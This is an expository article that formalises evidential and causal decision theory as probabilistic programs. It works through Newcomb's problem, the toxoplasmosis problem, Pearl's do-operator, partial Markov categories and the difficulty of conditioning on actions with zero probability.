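# Evidential and Causal Decision Theory as Probabilistic Programs and in Sequential Environments

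## Background: two rules for choosing and what a probabilistic program is

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose under uncertainty. Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) are two rules for choosing, and both select the available action with the highest expected utility. They differ in the probabilities they use to calculate it. EDT uses the probabilities the agent would hold after learning that it had taken the action, so the action counts as evidence even about things it cannot affect. CDT uses the probabilities that would result from intervening to set the action, so the action changes only the probabilities of things it can affect.

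The dispute goes back to 1969, when the philosopher Robert Nozick published a puzzle invented by the physicist William Newcomb. In this puzzle, Richard Jeffrey's version of expected utility, which uses probabilities conditional on the act, favours an act that leaves the agent worse off in every state of the world. *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978) built on a suggestion by Robert Stalnaker and separated the causal rule from the evidential one. The computer scientist Judea Pearl later developed a calculus of interventions that many authors now use to state CDT. A program with random steps can serve the same purpose as Pearl's causal models, and running it is one way to compute what each rule recommends.

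### Expected utility and the two formulas

An action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by each outcome's probability given the action. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker decides whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. With the umbrella, the walker ends up dry but encumbered, which has utility 5 whatever the weather. Without it, the utility is 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine. Taking the umbrella has expected utility 5 and leaving it has 0.6 · 0 + 0.4 · 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

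That example used the same probability, 0.6, for both actions, but often the probability depends on the action. Studying, for instance, raises the probability of passing an exam. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, a student overlooks this if she reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail, and so stays in bed. The probabilities therefore have to be probabilities *given the action*, and EDT and CDT are two readings of "given".

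Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, write both rules for an agent that takes one action $a$ and then receives one percept $e$ (their word for the outcome), which fixes the utility $u(e)$. The world also has a hidden state $s$: facts, possibly including facts about the agent, that the agent cannot see when it chooses. The hidden state may influence both the action and the percept, so the agent's model of the situation factors as

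$$P(s,a,e)=P(s)\cdot P(a\mid s)\cdot P(e\mid s,a).$$

Of these three factors, the middle one is unusual. It gives the probability of the agent's own action in each hidden state, which means that the agent appears in its own model as one more thing to predict. The two rules are then

$$\text{EDT:}\quad \arg\max_a \sum_e P(e\mid a)\,u(e),\qquad P(e\mid a)=\sum_s P(e\mid s,a)\,P(s\mid a)$$

$$\text{CDT:}\quad \arg\max_a \sum_e P(e\mid \mathrm{do}(a))\,u(e),\qquad P(e\mid \mathrm{do}(a))=\sum_s P(e\mid s,a)\,P(s)$$

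The two rules differ only in the last term, where EDT weights each hidden state by $P(s\mid a)$ and CDT uses $P(s)$. By Bayes' rule, $P(s\mid a)=P(a\mid s)P(s)/P(a)$, so the weights are equal and the rules agree whenever the action is equally likely in every hidden state.

A defender of CDT holds that an action under my direct control should not change my beliefs about things the action does not cause. Everitt and colleagues give the evidentialist reply that an action which is likelier in some hidden states than in others carries information about those states, regardless of the direction of causation. Another objection to the evidential formula is that it divides by $P(a)$. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi have argued that someone who is still deliberating should not assign probabilities to the acts under deliberation, which would leave the ratio undefined. James Joyce, a causal decision theorist,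 thinks a deliberator may sensibly assign such probabilities, though CDT does not need them.

### Newcomb's problem

An agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds a thousand dollars, and an opaque box holds either a million dollars or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast one-boxing. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, states conditions that most tellings leave implicit: nobody can change the contents after the predictor fills the boxes, the agent has ample time to think after that, the predictor cannot see the future, and the agent cares only about the money from this one episode.

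The hidden state here is the content of the opaque box. Because the predictor is reliable, the box is probably full given one-boxing and probably empty given two-boxing, so EDT favours one-boxing. Under CDT, the probability that the box is full is the same for both actions, so two-boxing brings a thousand dollars more whatever that probability is. With these stakes, the two rules recommend different actions even if the predictor's accuracy is only slightly above one half. Everitt and colleagues give examples of predictors who do better than chance, such as employers who judge whether a job candidate is trustworthy, or spouses who guess at each other's faithfulness.

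The case for one-boxing is the track record. People who one-box nearly always leave with a million dollars, people who two-box nearly always leave with a thousand, and the agent can decide which group to join. The case for two-boxing is dominance: the contents of the boxes are already fixed, and taking both yields a thousand dollars more whatever they are. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* strengthens this argument by imagining a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque one is empty or full, and an agent who knows this in advance seems to have no reason to wait for the advice. On this view, the wealth of one-boxers is not a reason to one-box, just as business-class passengers are richer than economy passengers but did not become rich by buying the more expensive ticket.

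A causal decision theorist can accept that it may well be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor examines the agent, even if one-boxing is irrational when the time comes to choose. In a 2009 survey of philosophers with 931 responses, 31.4% favoured two-boxing and 21.3% one-boxing, and Neal counts fifty-seven years of debate without consensus. Neal would take both boxes against a predictor that exploits statistical patterns. But he argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the agent's thoughts, and that an agent that cannot tell whether it is the original or the simulation should take one box on causal grounds too.

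### The toxoplasmosis problem

The second standard example supports the other rule. A parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and gives them unpleasant symptoms. Someone hands the agent a kitten. Petting it is pleasant and does no harm, but people with the parasite are more likely to pet it.

Everitt and colleagues put numbers on it. The agent has the parasite with probability 0.5. An infected agent pets the kitten with probability 0.8 and a healthy one with probability 0.2. Petting is worth 1 and having the parasite costs 10. Bayes' rule gives a probability of infection of 0.8 given petting and 0.2 given not petting, so the evidential values are

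- petting: 0.8 · (−9) + 0.2 · 1 = −7
- not petting: 0.2 · (−10) + 0.8 · 0 = −2

and EDT is against petting. CDT keeps the probability of infection at 0.5 for both actions, which gives −4 for petting and −5 for abstaining. The causal gap of 1 is just the pleasure of petting, and it would be 1 for any prior probability of infection. In the evidential sum the same pleasure stands against 6 units of bad news, since petting raises the probability of a loss of 10 by 0.6.

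Most authors call this case the smoking lesion problem, in which a genetic lesion causes both a taste for smoking and cancer. Everitt and colleagues prefer the kitten version because everybody now knows that smoking causes cancer. The case is less divisive than Newcomb's problem. Abstaining has no effect on the parasite and only spares the agent evidence of having it, which seems a poor reason to give up something pleasant.

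Defenders of EDT reply that a realistic parasite would affect behaviour through a feeling. An agent that notices its fondness for the kitten already has evidence that it is infected, and petting the kitten provides no more. EDT then permits petting. This "tickle defence" covers agents that know their own desires and act on them, but critics such as David Lewis have pointed out that not every agent does. The defence also adds an observed fact to the model. In the original model, the evidential values are still −7 and −2.

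### Probabilistic programs, conditioning and intervention

A probabilistic program is a program some of whose steps draw random values, so that each run yields a sample from a probability distribution. Let `flip(p)` be a step that returns true with probability p. The following three lines simplify a medical example in Probabilistic Models of Cognition's *Patterns of inference*, a chapter of an online textbook that uses the programming language Church:

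```
cold  = flip(0.02)
cough = (cold and flip(0.5)) or flip(0.01)
fever = (cold and flip(0.3)) or flip(0.01)
```

A cold can cause two symptoms, one of which is a cough, and each symptom occasionally occurs without a cold. In 10,000 runs of the program, about 200 should include a cold. About 101 of those should also include a cough, as should about 98 of the 9,800 runs without a cold.

Conditioning means keeping only the runs in which a stated fact holds and rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. In the program, this is one extra line, `OBSERVE cough = true`. It leaves 199 of the 10,000 runs, and 101 of them have a cold, so the probability of a cold rises from 2% to about 51%. The probability of a fever also rises, from 1.6% to 16%, although coughing does not cause fever in this program. The *Conditioning* chapter of Probabilistic Models of Cognition describes conditioning as a loop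 that reruns the program until the condition is true. The loop's long-run frequencies match the usual definition of conditional probability, $P(\text{cold},\text{cough})/P(\text{cough})$.

Intervening on a variable means replacing the step that sets it with one that assigns a fixed value, and leaving every other step unchanged. Here the second line becomes `cough = true`. All 10,000 runs now contain a cough, so none are discarded. The first line is unchanged, so 200 runs still contain a cold. The probability of a cold therefore stays at 2% and the probability of a fever at 1.6%. The textbook illustrates this with a patient who coughs because somebody exposed them to dust, so the cough is not a sign of a cold.

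The two operations can agree when we reason from a cause to its effect. A cough occurs in 50.5% of runs whether we set `cold = true` by hand or keep only the runs where a cold happened by chance, because no earlier line influences `cold`. The operations differ only when the variable has causes of its own, as the agent's action does in both problems above. Petting the kitten, like coughing, depends on earlier lines of the program. An evidential agent adds an OBSERVE line for its action, and a causal agent overwrites the line that sets it.

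### The do-operator

Pearl's do-operator is the same edit in the notation of probability. Draw an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly influences, with no loops, and the joint distribution becomes a product with one factor for each variable given its parents, the variables with arrows into it. Intervening on $x_j$ deletes the factor for $x_j$ and puts the chosen value $b$ wherever $x_j$ appears in the others:

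$$P(x_1,\dots,x_{j-1},x_{j+1},\dots,x_n\mid \mathrm{do}(x_j:=b))=\prod_{i\neq j}P(x_i\mid pa_i),$$

where $pa_i$ stands for the parents of $x_i$. The medical program has the distribution $P(\text{cold})P(\text{cough}\mid\text{cold})P(\text{fever}\mid\text{cold})$. Under do(cough = true) the middle factor goes and $P(\text{cold})P(\text{fever}\mid\text{cold})$ remains. Conditioning keeps that factor, which is 0.505 with a cold and 0.01 without, and divides the whole product by $P(\text{cough})$; the kept factor is what shifts belief towards the cold. In the decision model, deleting $P(a\mid s)$ leaves $P(s)P(e\mid s,a)$, and summing over $s$ gives the CDT formula.

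*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) does this for the smoking lesion with four assignments, one each for lesion, smoking, cancer and utility. An intervention on smoking deletes its assignment and replaces smoking with a constant in the others, which is nearly what a programmer would do to the source code.

The operator's result depends on the direction of the arrows as well as the probabilities. Suppose someone rewrote the medical program to draw the cough first, with probability 0.0199, and then the cold, with probability about 0.51 after a cough and 0.01 otherwise. Every combination of cold, cough and fever would be as frequent as before, and every OBSERVE line would give the same answer. But overwriting the cough line would now raise the probability of a cold to about 51%. A user of CDT therefore has to specify the direction of influence, and may get it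 wrong, whereas EDT needs only the joint distribution.

Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening*, think this machinery shows that much of the quarrel is misplaced, because it depends on whether one conditions on an event or on an action to bring that event about. Stern's *Decision and Intervention* (2019) summarizes their position as a single norm, maximizing conditional expected utility, which yields causal advice for an agent that represents itself as intervening and evidential advice for one that does not. Glymour and Meek take no stand on whether an agent should represent itself as intervening, and much of the old disagreement remains over that question.

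### Why Savage's formulation does not settle the matter

An older rule, from the statistician Leonard Savage, can serve as either EDT or CDT. As Everitt and colleagues state it, the rule takes a fixed distribution $P_a$ over percepts for each action $a$ and picks the action that maximizes $\sum_e P_a(e)u(e)$. The rule is EDT if $P_a$ is $P(\cdot\mid a)$ and CDT if $P_a$ is $P(\cdot\mid\mathrm{do}(a))$. For a program that plays chess, there is little doubt about what $P_a$ should be, because the game contains no information about the player beyond the moves. In the toxoplasmosis problem, however, somebody has to decide whether $P_{\text{pet}}$ makes the parasite 80% likely or 50% likely.

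In Savage's presentation, the probability $P_a$ of an outcome is the sum of the unconditional probabilities of the states in which action $a$ leads to that outcome. If the states in Newcomb's problem are "box full" and "box empty", calculating with these probabilities favours taking two boxes, as CDT does. If the states are instead "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", one-boxing pays a million dollars in the first state and nothing in the second, while two-boxing pays a thousand in the first and 1,001,000 in the second. With a reliable predictor, the same calculation then favours taking one box. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* locates the difference between the two theories in this choice of states. EDT requires states that are probabilistically independent of the acts, which "right" and "wrong" are if the predictor is equally accurate about both choices. CDT requires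 states that are causally independent of the acts, as the contents of the box are.

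## Writing a decision problem as a program

Writing a decision problem as a program requires specifying what depends on what, because the line that sets each variable must name any other variables it uses. Newcomb's problem is a good test because its usual description leaves one dependence unspecified. *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems* (Di Lavore, Jacobs and Román, 2024) uses a version in which the open box holds $1, the closed box holds $10 or nothing, and the predictor is right 80% of the time.

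### From the story to the code

The first step is to list the variables and their possible values. Here the variables are the prediction (one box or two), the choice (one box or two) and the payoff. The contents of the closed box do not need a separate variable, because the prediction determines them.

The next step is to order the variables so that each comes after whatever influences it. Sjölander translates the English story into assignments this way and lets neither the choice nor the prediction depend on the other. The choice cannot cause the prediction, because the prediction comes earlier, and the prediction cannot influence the choice, because the agent does not know it. Since the two still usually agree, something else in the program has to explain the agreement.

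The choice also needs an action prior, the probabilities that the model gives to the possible actions before the agent chooses. Without this prior, the program lists payoffs but doesn't define a joint distribution. The simplest prior gives each action a probability of one half. The modeller must also state how the predictor gets its information, which most versions of the story leave vague. The last line computes the payoff, which is $10 if the predictor forecast one-boxing, plus $1 if the agent takes both boxes.

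"Right 80% of the time" needs a reading too. If 80% of people take both boxes, a predictor that always forecasts two-boxing is right 80% of the time and never right about a one-boxer. Neal therefore asks for the same accuracy $R$ in both groups:

$$P(\text{predicted one}\mid\text{takes one})=P(\text{predicted two}\mid\text{takes two})=R.$$

### Three programs with one table

In the programs below, `uniform` picks each option with equal probability, `other(x)` returns the option that is not x, and `pay` applies the payoff rule.

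In program (a), the agent's disposition causes both the prediction and the choice. The agent acts on its disposition, and the predictor reads it correctly 80% of the time.

```
disposition = uniform(one, two)
prediction  = disposition if flip(0.8) else other(disposition)
choice      = disposition
payoff      = pay(prediction, choice)
```

Program (b) follows Di Lavore and colleagues. It draws the prediction and the choice independently, as if the predictor knew nothing about the choice. An OBSERVE line then keeps most matching pairs and few mismatched ones.

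```
prediction = uniform(one, two)
choice     = uniform(one, two)
correct    = flip(0.8) if prediction == choice else flip(0.2)
OBSERVE correct = true
payoff     = pay(prediction, choice)
```

In program (c), the predictor runs the agent's policy and gets the result wrong 20% of the time. In a one-off choice, the policy is just the code that returns an action.

```
policy     = uniform(always_one, always_two)
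simulated  = policy()
prediction = simulated if flip(0.8) else other(simulated)
choice     = policy()
payoff     = pay(prediction, choice)
```

All three programs give the same joint probabilities, shown here with the payoffs:

| | Predicted one-boxing | Predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | 0.4 ($10) | 0.1 ($0) |
| Takes both boxes | 0.1 ($11) | 0.4 ($1) |

In (a), half of all runs have a one-boxing disposition, and the prediction agrees in 80% of those. The top left cell is therefore 0.5 · 0.8 = 0.4. The arithmetic for (c) is the same, with the policy in place of the disposition. In (b), each of the four pairs starts at 0.25. The OBSERVE line leaves 0.25 · 0.8 = 0.2 for each matching pair and 0.25 · 0.2 = 0.05 for each mismatch. The four values add up to 0.5, so rescaling doubles them.

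The line that picks the policy in (c) runs only once, and the table depends on this. If the policy itself tossed a coin, the predictor's call and the agent's call would each toss it separately, and the prediction would match the choice only half the time. The action prior in (c) therefore has to represent uncertainty about which code the agent runs, rather than randomness inside that code.

No one could distinguish the three programs from a record of predictions and choices, however long. But (b) behaves differently from (a) and (c) when the prior is not uniform. Suppose that only 15% of agents take one box. Changing the first line of (a) or (c) to match leaves the predictor 80% accurate about both one-boxers and two-boxers. Program (b) has separate lines for the prediction and the choice, and if both draw one-boxing with probability 0.15, the prediction is right for about 41% of one-boxers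 and 96% of two-boxers. This is because the 0.8 in (b) is a weight on matching pairs, which equals the predictor's accuracy only when the prediction line is uniform.

### Which words support which program

Program (a) fits versions of the problem in which the predictor studies the person. In Neal's version, the predictor examines each participant and may know their school grades and place of birth, facts that came before the choice and may have influenced it.

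The modeller still has to decide what the disposition consists of. Sjölander separates background factors such as age, sex and education from the decision theory that the agent follows, and draws an arrow from that theory to the prediction because a predictor might also pick up things the theory affects, such as eye movements or neural activity. Teaching people a different theory would then change the forecasts, but it would not if the predictor could only look up their age and education. Sjölander then asks which theory a policy-maker should promote. Assuming that people's models are correct and that theories recommending the same act lead to the same forecasts, a population of CDT agents does better than one of EDT agents if the switch to CDT raises the probability of a two-boxing forecast by less than the ratio of the smaller sum to the larger, here 1/10.

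Program (b) is based on the track record. In the story, predictions and choices usually match, and the OBSERVE line expresses this without adding a mechanism. Di Lavore and colleagues intend OBSERVE as a declaration that a condition holds. Read as a literal process, the program would describe an organizer who makes forecasts at random and then deletes most of the wrong ones from the record, and nobody interprets the story that way.

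Program (c) is based on stronger descriptions of the predictor, such as a being that "can precisely predict your choices". The causal decision theorist David Lewis called simulation "the potentially predictive process par excellence". Programs (c) and (a) have the same causal diagram, in which the prediction and the choice share one source. But in (c) that source is the code the agent uses to decide, so changing the code also changes the prediction.

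### How a predictor could work

Neal asks how anyone could build such a predictor and starts with ordinary statistics. The predictor sorts people into categories, for instance by birthplace, height and whether they have taken a philosophy course, and estimates the share of one-boxers in each. Suppose that 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% to a category in which 55% do. Forecasting the majority choice in each category would correctly predict about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. To make these two rates equal, the predictor has to randomize some of its forecasts. If it forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the small category and for a random 13.9% of the large one, it correctly predicts about 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers.

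The predictor has to deceive people to collect its data, because answers to a hypothetical question are a poor guide to what they would do with real money. It persuades trial participants that it already has a certain accuracy, then watches what they choose. If the data do not support that accuracy, it tries again with new people and a lower figure. The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky did something similar in 1992. They told 40 people that a program from MIT had analysed their answers to earlier questions, and 65% of them took one box. The program did not exist, but a simple rule that Shafir and Tversky later fitted to the earlier answers would have been right about 70% of the time. Neal thinks this is probably an overestimate, because they fitted and tested the rule on the same 40 people.

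Prediction by category is a form of program (a). For it to make a proper Newcomb's problem, Neal requires that nothing the agent knows about itself should change the probability that the prediction is right, given its choice. An agent that knows its own category, and how often the predictor forecasts one-boxing there, fails this condition, because it already knows the odds that the box is full and learns nothing more from its choice. Neal finds this fault in a published story about an oracle who asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant knows that such students overwhelmingly take both boxes, so she can work out that the closed box is empty before she decides.

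Deliberate randomizing can cause the same problem. Suppose half of all people take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, and the predictor can tell perfectly which half a person belongs to. The joint table of forecast and action is again 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4. But someone who has decided to one-box with probability 0.8 can infer that the forecast is one-boxing, whichever action they end up taking.

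A predictor need not examine the agent. In what Neal calls the impersonal Newcomb problem, the predictor estimates which choice is more common in the population and predicts that choice for everyone. Participants might know that 80% of people make the same choice, but not which choice it is. If they think both possibilities are equally likely and regard themselves as typical, their beliefs again form the same table. But all the closed boxes have the same contents, so people who take both boxes always leave with $1 more than people who take only the closed box.

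Neal uses this case to argue for two-boxing wherever a common cause explains the predictor's success. An agent that knew the cause would take both boxes whatever the cause was, so an agent that doesn't know it should do the same. Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT, replies to such arguments that the agent's choice is evidence of what is in the box only until it learns the cause, so learning the cause changes the problem and may reasonably change the choice. I think Ahmed is right that reasoning from the informed agent to the uninformed one assumes part of what is in dispute.

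Program (c) suits a predictor with much higher accuracy. Neal thinks a nearly perfect predictor has to simulate the agent, because a decision may depend on whether a memory surfaces or a pencil lead breaks during the deliberation. Simulating a human being this well is far beyond present technology, and quantum physics rules out a perfect copy. An artificial intelligence on a digital computer would be easy to copy and run in advance, though Neal treats its choice as a separate problem. The 20% error in (c) is a little odd on this account, since a simulation good enough to pass for the agent should seldom be wrong. For such cases, Neal suggests a careless assistant who sometimes fills the boxes incorrectly.

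### Does formalization dispel confusion?

Di Lavore and colleagues make the broad claim that "proper formalisation dispels confusion". In their notation, an arrow marks a value being drawn, OBSERVE works as before, and RETURN names the variable of interest. The reader writes the remaining probabilities beside each line and rescales them at the end.

Their best evidence comes from two puzzles. In the Monty Hall problem, a car is behind one of three doors and the player picks the middle one. The host, who knows where the car is, opens a different door that hides a goat, in this case the left one. The player must then decide whether to switch to the door on the right.

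```
car  ← uniform{left, middle, right}
host ← case car of
         left:   right
         middle: uniform{left, right}
         right:  left
OBSERVE(host = left)
RETURN(car)
```

The host has to open the left door if the car is behind the right one, but opens it only half the time if the car is behind the middle one. After the OBSERVE line, the middle door has probability 1/6 and the right door 1/3, which rescale to 1/3 and 2/3, so the player should switch. In the Monty Fall problem, the host slips on a banana peel and accidentally knocks the left door open, and there happens to be no car behind it.

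```
car ← uniform{left, middle, right}
OBSERVE(car ≠ left)
RETURN(car)
```

Now the two remaining doors have probability 1/2 each, and switching gains nothing. Jeffrey Rosenthal, who devised this variant, suggested that people who rejected the well-known answer to Monty Hall may have been thinking of something like the accident. If two people who disagreed about the answer wrote out their programs, they would find the line where they differed.

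Newcomb's problem is harder to settle this way. Di Lavore and colleagues value each option by adding `OBSERVE(choice = ...)` to program (b), and the result favours one box. Everyone in the Monty Hall dispute can agree that the player should condition on the door the host opened, but causal decision theorists deny that an agent should condition on its own choice when valuing its options. They cannot express their side of the argument in this notation, because it has no statement for an intervention. Di Lavore and colleagues call it "generally accepted" that ignoring statistical correlations produces a wrong answer here, but two-boxers outnumbered one-boxers in the 2009 survey of philosophers.

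The matching line in (b) is not neutral either. The language treats requiring the prediction to equal the choice the same as requiring the choice to equal the prediction, so a reader of the program cannot tell whether the predictor tracks the agent or the agent somehow obeys the predictor. The case for two-boxing depends on the predictor having already filled the box, and (b) leaves that fact out. Even if someone overwrote the choice line, the OBSERVE line would remain in force, and the prediction would tend to follow the new choice.

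In an earlier paper, *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories*, Di Lavore and Román (2023) impose the same match between prediction and action, using diagrams instead of code, and explicitly present the result as a formalization of EDT. They also consider a version in which both boxes are transparent, and conclude that EDT still recommends taking only one. According to Neal, advocates of both EDT and CDT widely agree that the agent should take both boxes in this version. The formal version helps to locate this disagreement. Di Lavore and Román condition on the action alone, but an agent that can see the $10 would also add `OBSERVE(prediction = one)`, after which taking both boxes pays $11 and taking one pays $10.

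## Computing the evidential choice by conditioning

An EDT agent values an action by adding an OBSERVE line for it to the program and averaging the payoff over the runs that satisfy that line. The agent does this for each available action, starting from the original program each time, and chooses the action with the highest average.

### The calculation

Take program (a) of the small Newcomb's problem, in which a disposition causes both the prediction and the choice. Adding `OBSERVE choice = one` crosses out every run in which the agent takes both boxes. The remaining runs have probability 0.4 with a payoff of $10 and 0.1 with a payoff of $0. These add up to 0.5, and dividing by 0.5 turns them into 0.8 and 0.2. The line `OBSERVE choice = two` instead leaves 0.1 with a payoff of $11 and 0.4 with a payoff of $1, which rescale to 0.2 and 0.8. The expected payoffs are

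- one box: 0.8 · $10 + 0.2 · $0 = $8
- both boxes: 0.2 · $11 + 0.8 · $1 = $3

and EDT takes one box. Programs (b) and (c) give the same $8 and $3, because conditioning uses only the joint probabilities and all three programs share those. An evidential agent therefore doesn't need to know how the predictor works.

For a predictor with accuracy $r$, one-boxing has an expected value of $10r$ dollars and two-boxing $11-10r$ dollars, so EDT favours one-boxing whenever the accuracy exceeds 55%. With a perfect predictor, one-boxing is worth 10 dollars and two-boxing 1 dollar.

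The action prior does not affect these values in program (a). If only 15% of agents take one box, `OBSERVE choice = one` leaves probabilities of 0.12 and 0.03, which still rescale to 0.8 and 0.2. Without rescaling, the sums would be 0.15 · $8 = $1.20 for one box and 0.85 · $3 = $2.55 for both, so two-boxing would look better only because it is more common.

### Probabilities that sum to less than one

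Di Lavore and colleagues make the crossing-out precise with subdistributions. A subdistribution is a list of possibilities whose probabilities may sum to less than one, and the shortfall is the probability that a run has failed some OBSERVE line. They write a subdistribution beside each line of a program. A line that draws a value splits each entry into one entry per possible value. An OBSERVE line multiplies the probabilities of entries that violate it by zero and leaves the others unchanged.

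Program (b) shows how the total shrinks:

| Prediction, choice | After both draws | After `OBSERVE correct = true` | After `OBSERVE choice = one` |
|---|---|---|---|
| one, one | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| one, two | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 |
| two, one | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| two, two | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The total in the last row is the validity, the probability that a run satisfies every OBSERVE line so far. Rescaling divides each entry by the validity, so here 0.2 and 0.05 become 0.8 and 0.2. A low validity means the observed facts were unlikely under the model. It does not measure how good the action is, and EDT discards it.

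Rescaling can wait until the end of the program. It can also happen after any earlier line, or after every line, without changing the final answer. If $f$ is the first part of a program, $g$ the rest, and $n$ stands for rescaling, the rule is

$$n(f\,;g)=n(n(f)\,;g),$$

where the semicolon means "followed by". In the table, rescaling the third column gives 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. Observing one-boxing then leaves 0.4 and 0.1, and these again rescale to 0.8 and 0.2.

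However, rescaling the second part by itself before joining it to the first is a mistake. One step in (b) passes a matching pair with probability 0.8 and a mismatched pair with probability 0.2. Rescaling this step separately for each pair would make every pair pass with certainty, and the prediction would then be independent of the choice. One-boxing would be worth $5 and two-boxing $6. The evidence in (b) consists entirely of the difference between the two pass rates, so the rescaling has to come after the step has acted on the earlier draws.

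### The same calculation in diagrams

Di Lavore and Román derive the evidential solution from a short list of axioms instead of from arithmetic on particular probabilities. Their framework, the partial Markov category, describes processes that someone can run one after another or side by side. In its diagrams, boxes stand for processes and wires carry values between them. Three special nodes act on the wires:

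- *Copy* splits a wire in two, so that two later boxes can use the same value.
- *Discard* ends a wire whose value no later box needs.
- *Compare* joins two wires. If their values are equal, it passes the value on, and otherwise the run fails.

The compare node serves the same function as OBSERVE. One axiom is that copying a value and then comparing the copies changes nothing. Another, the Frobenius axiom, implies that the two values are interchangeable after a successful comparison, so a later box may use either.

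Partial Markov categories drop a rule that holds in ordinary Markov categories, which describe random processes that never fail. The rule says that running a process and discarding its output is the same as not running it. This is reasonable for a coin toss that nobody looks at, but it would be wrong for a comparison, because a failed comparison eliminates the run even if no later step uses the result. Partial Markov categories also don't, in general, treat running a process twice as the same as running it once and copying its output, since two tosses of a coin can give different results.

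A further axiom provides conditional probabilities by requiring that any process with two outputs can be split into a step that produces the first output and a step that produces the second given the first. Rescaling is the special case in which the first step only determines whether the run survives. Together with the compare node, the axiom also yields Bayes' theorem, up to a constant factor that rescaling removes.

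In the diagram for Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, one box samples the action and another samples the prediction, each with equal probabilities. A compare node requires the two to match. To evaluate a candidate action $x$, Di Lavore and Román add a second compare node, which requires the agent's action to equal $x$. The action, the prediction and $x$ are now all equal, so $x$ can replace both inputs to the box that computes the payoff. The two random draws contribute a factor of ½ · ½ = ¼, which rescaling removes. The result is the payoff for doing $x$ when the predictor has predicted $x$. In the small version of the problem, that is $10 for taking one box and $1 for taking both.

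If the predictor is right 80% of the time, a noisy test replaces the first comparison. The axioms then allow us to substitute $x$ for the agent's action but not for the prediction, which stays random, and the calculation gives the same 0.8 and 0.2 as before.

An argument from axioms applies to anything that satisfies them. *Partial Markov Categories* (Di Lavore, Román and Sobociński, 2025), an extended version of this work, lists other examples, including relations, which record which outcomes are possible but not how probable they are. With a perfect predictor, the only possible payoff from one-boxing is $10 and the only possible payoff from two-boxing is $1, so EDT's answer doesn't depend on the equal probabilities in the diagram. The claim that an agent *should* value an action by conditioning on it comes from the definition of the evidential choice, which adds the second compare node,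 and not from the axioms.

### Actions with probability zero

Suppose the agent is certain that it will take both boxes, so that the first line of (a) reads `disposition = two`. Then `OBSERVE choice = one` removes every run. The validity is zero, so the value of one-boxing is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

According to Di Lavore and Román, if the probabilities must sum to one, any distribution can serve as the conditional in such a case, because the joint distribution doesn't constrain it. They add that the conditional fails if the probabilities may sum to less than one. Neither result helps the agent, and an arbitrary value can make the agent's certainty self-confirming. If the modeller assigns $0 to one-boxing, the agent compares $0 with $3 and takes both boxes, as it was sure it would. If the modeller assigns $10, the agent takes one box and its certainty was mistaken.

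The problem gets worse as the agent's knowledge of itself improves. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) points out that a sufficiently accurate description of the world gives probability zero to every action the agent will not take. The agent could then evaluate only the action it was going to take anyway.

### Rare actions and exact values

An action with a small positive probability has a well-defined value, but estimating it by sampling may take a long time. Rejection sampling reruns a program until its conditions hold. The average number of runs per accepted run is one divided by the validity, which equals $1/P(a)$ if only the action is observed. This average is two for program (a) and four for program (b), because the matching line in (b) rejects half of the runs and the action line then rejects half of the rest.

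If one-boxing had probability 0.001 in program (a), each accepted sample would take about a thousand runs. The payoff from one-boxing has a standard deviation of $4, so estimating its average with a standard error of 10 cents would take 1,600 accepted samples, or about 1.6 million runs. Listing all the combinations, as in the table above, avoids sampling but soon becomes impractical in larger programs.

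With continuous variables, the observed event can again have probability zero. Suppose that half of all gamblers are cautious and half are bold. Cautious gamblers choose a stake from a normal distribution with mean 2, bold ones from a normal distribution with mean 4, and both distributions have standard deviation 1. Any exact stake has probability zero, so an OBSERVE line that compares the sampled stake with 4 leaves no probability to rescale, even though a stake of 4 is clearly evidence that the gambler is bold.

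One solution is to accept any stake within 0.01 of the target, which takes about 220 runs per accepted sample. The other is to compare probability densities. The density at 4 is about 7.4 times as high for bold gamblers as for cautious ones, so the gambler is bold with probability 88%. The construction in *Partial Markov Categories* takes the second approach. It adds the observation of a fixed value as a basic step, after which later steps may use that value in place of the observed variable. It then computes the result from the original model's conditional probabilities, without deleting any runs. The modeller still has to choose sensible conditionals, usually ones with continuous densities, because changing a conditional at a single point does not change the joint distribution.

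### Giving every action a small probability

The usual fix for the zero-probability problem is to require the model to give every action positive probability. Everitt and colleagues require this in every hidden state, after every history that is possible in that state. Their condition is stricter than necessary for a single choice. In (a), an agent with a two-boxing disposition never takes one box, but the calculation works because one-boxing has positive probability overall.

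Their agent follows a deterministic policy, but its model is uncertain about the actions that the policy determines. They accept this mismatch because the model represents the agent's beliefs while planning, and they assume that the agent does not know its own future actions. The agent must also keep the result of its calculation out of this model. Otherwise, the actions it rejects would again have probability zero, and conditioning on them would be undefined.

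It also matters where in the program the small probability goes. Here are two ways to repair the model of an agent that almost always takes both boxes. The prediction line is the same in both. The first is uncertain about the disposition:

```
disposition = one if flip(0.001) else two
choice      = disposition
```

The second is certain of the disposition and allows for a slip:

```
disposition = two
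choice      = one if flip(0.001) else disposition
```

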